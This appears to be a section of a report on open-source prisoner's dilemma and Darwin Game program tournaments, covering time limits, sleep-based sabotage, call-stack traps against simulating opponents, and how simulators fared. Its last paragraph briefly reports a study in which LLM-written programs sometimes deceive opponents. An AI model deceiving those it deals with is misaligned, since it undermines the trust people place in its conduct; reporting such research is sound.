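The other program would cooperate in response if it found the proof it needs, but it can't find one. ProofBot defects only because Peano arithmetic does not prove a certain statement, so a proof that ProofBot defects would have to show that this statement has no proof. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof would prove the axioms consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Both programs therefore defect, and each player gets 1.

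## Program tournaments: time limits, crashes and traps

Several people have run program games as contests, using a computer to run the submitted programs. An organiser can't wait forever for a program to halt, so each set a time limit and a penalty for exceeding it. The contests differ mainly in the penalty, which largely determined how risky it was to run an opponent's program.

### The contests and their rules

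Alex Mennen ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong in 2013. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs took part. Each program received its opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to return C or D. If it ran out of time, crashed or returned anything else, it got the payoff of a cooperator, and its opponent got the payoff of someone facing a defector. With this report's usual payoffs, a program that runs out of time gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, in each case 1 less than if it had defected. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain from looping or from tricking another program into looping.

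An iterated version followed on the same forum in 2014, with 11 programs and 100 rounds per match. Programs could not read each other's code, but they could run each other from any history of play, real or invented. The time limit was 5 seconds per round, and according to one contestant, a program that ran out of time defected.

In *The Darwin Game* (2020), an organiser writing as lsusr announced a tournament with a different base game. On each turn, both players name a whole number from 0 to 5, and if the two numbers add up to 5 or less, each player scores their own number. Programs that scored more points got more copies in the next round. There were 54 programs, 21 of them simple ones by lsusr. Programs could read each other's Python code, but lsusr warned that infinite recursion might lead to disqualification, which meant removing the whole program, not just the copy responsible, and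 restarting the game. One contestant, Taleuntum, worked with a limit of 0.05 seconds for setting up and playing 100 moves.

*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* was a contest that Isaac King ran on the prediction market Manifold, in which JavaScript programs had one second per game. King removed any program that exceeded the limit, crashed or returned an invalid result, then reset all scores and started again. He received 62 programs, excluded eight beforehand and removed twelve during play, which left 42. Eight of the twelve had syntax errors, three returned something other than 0 or 1, and one simulated an opponent it should not have simulated.

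King announced a milder rule for a sequel, which Manifold also hosted. A program that fails to answer gets 0 for that game, and an opponent that does answer gets 3, whatever it played. This is close to Fortnow's rule but more generous to cooperators, who can otherwise get at most 2 in King's game.

All four versions of the prisoner's dilemma give each player 1 for mutual defection. The table shows what changes if one of two defecting programs gets the other to run over:

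| Contest | Time limit | Program that runs over gets | Its defecting opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2013 | 10 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 5 seconds per round | 1 | 1 |
| JavaScript contest | 1 second per game | removal from the contest | a restart with one rival fewer |
| JavaScript sequel | 1 second per game | 0 | 3 |

Only the 2014 rule makes this kind of sabotage useless. In 2013 it made the opponent lose a point, and in the sequel the saboteur would also gain two.

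### What a time limit changes

With a time limit, every run ends, so a referee doesn't need to know whether a program would ever halt. Copy against Copy therefore has a result under every rule. Under the 2013 rule, both programs exceed the limit and each player gets 0, as under Fortnow's rule. Under the 2014 rule, both count as defecting and each gets 1. In the first JavaScript contest, where programs also played themselves, King would have removed Copy.

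A program's running time includes the time it spends running other programs, so a simulator always needs more time than the program it simulates. Taleuntum gave up on a simulator for the Darwin Game for this reason. It would have tried several strategies against each opponent and picked the best, but if an opponent used even half the time limit, simulating it against two strategies would take too long.

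A program that simulates its opponent can avoid running forever by putting a timer on the simulation and choosing an action in case the time runs out. Suppose Copy stops its simulation after 4 seconds and then cooperates. When two such programs meet, each real program's timer starts before the timers of the programs it simulates, so the real program's timer runs out first, and both programs cooperate. If they defected after 4 seconds instead, both would defect. The time-out action therefore has the same role as the action in the first line of the ε-grounded FairBot.

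An opponent can cause a time-out deliberately. A program that sleeps for 5 seconds and then defects gets a payoff of 4 against a program that cooperates after a time-out. Two entries in the 2014 contest, SimpleTFTseerBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, defected when a simulation did not finish, but TwoFacedTit cooperated with any opponent that took more than 10 milliseconds to respond.

Timers inside timers also caused a bug in the 2014 tournament code, which a contestant found while testing a program called TrollBot. TrollBot ran its opponent for up to 10 milliseconds against MirrorBot, a program that copies its opponent, and then did the opposite of what it saw. If the time ran out, it cooperated. Against an opponent called SmarterMirrorBot, this happened:

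1. TrollBot started its timer and ran SmarterMirrorBot against MirrorBot.
2. The simulated SmarterMirrorBot started a timer of its own and ran MirrorBot against MirrorBot, a match that never ends.
3. TrollBot's timer went off first, and should have stopped everything below it.
4. SmarterMirrorBot's timer intercepted the signal and reported that the innermost match had timed out, so SmarterMirrorBot cooperated.
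5. TrollBot received this answer and defected.

TrollBot won 500 to 0 over 100 rounds because it ran out of time and the tournament code recorded the time-out as its opponent's. Another contestant traced the error and suggested a fix, though the result could still depend on which timer the computer happened to handle first.

### A slow opponent

In the 2013 contest, a player called Quinn submitted a program that cooperated with unconditional cooperators and, against everyone else, slept for 9 seconds and then defected. HonoreDB's program ran its opponent twice against a disguised defector, to find out whether the opponent would cooperate with anyone. If it cooperated both times, HonoreDB's program defected. Otherwise, it ran the opponent again and copied its action. When the two programs met, HonoreDB's ran out of time:

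| Time | HonoreDB's program | Quinn's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | starts its first simulation of Quinn's program | goes to sleep |
| 9 seconds | sees a defection and starts the second simulation | defects, within the limit |
| 10 seconds | the referee stops it | has already finished |

Quinn got 1 and HonoreDB got 0. HonoreDB's program would have needed at least 27 seconds to run two simulations and a third to copy the action. It would then have defected, and both players would have got 1. The time Quinn's code slept inside HonoreDB's program counted toward HonoreDB's time limit, while Quinn's own program used only 9 of its 10 seconds. Sleeping would also have reduced Quinn's payoff under Fortnow's discount, but it did not under the fixed limit.

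Quinn reasoned that anyone who ran the program twice would discover that it defects, and would defect too. Quinn would get 1 in any case and might as well take a point from the opponent. Before the contest, a commenter had warned Mennen that taking a point from an opponent would be worthwhile because it improves a player's relative position. Mennen agreed, but expected the effect to be small if there were many entries.

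Several simulating programs avoided the problem by running a timer alongside the simulation and defecting if the opponent was too slow. Quinn had heard that some players might delete sleep instructions from an opponent's code before running it, and added a check meant to detect this.

Readers of the results proposed other remedies. One was to ban timing functions and give both players −1 if a program failed to halt. This would end Quinn's kind of sabotage but make threats to loop effective, because the victim of the Threat program would get 0 by giving in and −1 by refusing. Another reader asked about a language without endless loops, like Tennenholtz's, but that would have ruled out simulating arbitrary opponents.

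### Traps for simulators

StepBot and the ε-grounded FairBot rely on a simulated program being unable to detect the simulation, but on a real computer it often can. Taleuntum described two ways to do this in the Darwin Game. Some simulators created a fresh copy of the opponent on every turn and gave it the previous move, so a program could detect the simulation if it received a previous move but had no record of having played. A program could also inspect the call stack and find the simulator among the calls in progress. A simulator could avoid detection by running the opponent in a separate process, but this was too slow for the time limit.

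Taleuntum wrote a program that used the call stack to crash simulators. The crash would have disqualified the simulator, not Taleuntum's program. Taleuntum never submitted the program, but told the other members of an alliance that one like it was in the game. One of them later wrote that they might have submitted a simulator if they had not believed this.

A player called Measure set a trap that left the simulator running. When an opponent simulated MeasureBot, the simulated copy searched the call stack for the opponent's program and replaced its method for choosing moves with one that always returned 0. The real MeasureBot could not check whether the trap had worked, but it switched to naming 5 soon after its opponent began naming 0. The trap worked against AbstractSpyTreeBot, the first simulator written for the game.

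EarlyBirdMimicBot, by a player called Multicore, simulated only opponents whose code contained at most two opening parentheses. Every program needed two to define its required functions, which left none for calling other functions. This ruled out reading the call stack, and also random choices, which would have made the simulation misleading. The program played all other opponents without simulating them. Like Tennenholtz's grammar, this test requires only reading the text, but it doesn't guarantee halting, since a Python program can loop forever without using parentheses in the loop. Multicore suspected that somebody could get a trap past the test, and relied on nobody knowing about the test.

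Some players deliberately made their programs easy to simulate. Zvi, whose earlier game had inspired this one, submitted a program that used no random numbers and never looked at its opponent's code. Simulators could detect that it was safe to run and work out how to cooperate with it.

In the first JavaScript contest, King supplied a function for running opponents, but a program could recognise the function by its name. Multicore also entered this contest, with a program that fitted a replacement for the function into the 240-character limit and cooperated if the simulation crashed. It had no timer, so an opponent that recognised the simulation anyway and looped would have eliminated it. King removed bot 46 for simulating the wrong opponent, bot 42. Bot 42 stayed in the contest and scored 66 points, above the average of 59.5.

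Two other entries seem to have tried to waste 750 milliseconds, which would have been enough to stop an opponent from running them twice. But the JavaScript instruction they used only schedules something for later, so they return their answers immediately.

For the sequel, King isolated the programs from one another and let them set a time limit on each simulation. Multicore tested the new simulation function and found that, with a 200-millisecond limit, it regularly timed out even on simple programs. Isolation made traps harder to set but made simulation too slow to be reliable.

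### How the simulating programs did

The top three programs in the 2013 contest ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Each pair met only once, so luck mattered a great deal. For example, three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and Quinn's program came first with an average of 37.08 points, followed by selbram's with 36.15. The original winner, by Margaret Sy, fell to third. The top two averages differed by less than the one point a program could lose through a time-out.

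Selbram's program simulated its opponent and copied its action, but only if the opponent passed an additional test. Selbram had expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation. In the original run, however, the program defected against everyone, so its good result is little evidence of how well simulation works.

CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, both simulators, tied for first place in the 2014 contest. In 963 of 1,000 runs they shared the final with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, with all three cooperating throughout. They simulated an opponent to see whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. DavidMonRoBot limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that other simulators could run it without timing out.

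The fixed number of rounds can end the infinite regress without random numbers, because a program can simulate its opponent's moves in later rounds, and in the last round there are none left to simulate. One contestant described a program that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for the rest of the match. In round 98 it also simulates rounds 99 and 100, and defects at once if the opponent would defect in either. An opponent does best against this program by cooperating in every round, so two copies are in equilibrium.

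The simulators also won the other two contests, though not only by simulating. In the official run of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot was the sole survivor. But Multicore had also joined an alliance of programs that cooperated with exact copies of their shared code, and had found a way to pass the alliance's test with different code. The threat of disqualification mattered mostly before the game. In an earlier run with a faulty engine, which *The Darwin Game* also covers, lsusr did not have to disqualify any programs.

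Multicore's JavaScript program scored 85 points, the only score above the 84 that every program would have earned if all had cooperated. It simulated the opponent's current move and its next two moves after a defection. If the opponent would cooperate now and then defect twice, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, so it cooperated with opponents that punish defection and exploited those that don't. Tit for tat came 10th with 66 points, a constant defector 26th with 57, and a constant cooperator last with 42. Some entries cooperated only with particular opponents, and four of these favoured Multicore's program, but Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without this help.

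These rankings are weak evidence about program equilibria, because contestants want to finish ahead of the others, not just earn a high payoff. A contestant may therefore give up points to lower a rival's score. In 2014, TatForTit defected against CheeseBot near the end of their match and lost some points, but CheeseBot lost more. CheeseBot's author called this move stupid in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma but good in a tournament. Bettors on the JavaScript contest had a further motive, because they could bet on a program and then submit others that helped it.

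Most players in the contests also had only one attempt, against opponents they could not predict. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* drew several requests for a contest over many generations, in which programmers could respond to what had worked before. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies something similar with large language models as the programmers. The models' programs play repeatedly in pairs and compete in evolving populations. Some maximise their own payoff, some cooperate, and some deceive their opponents.
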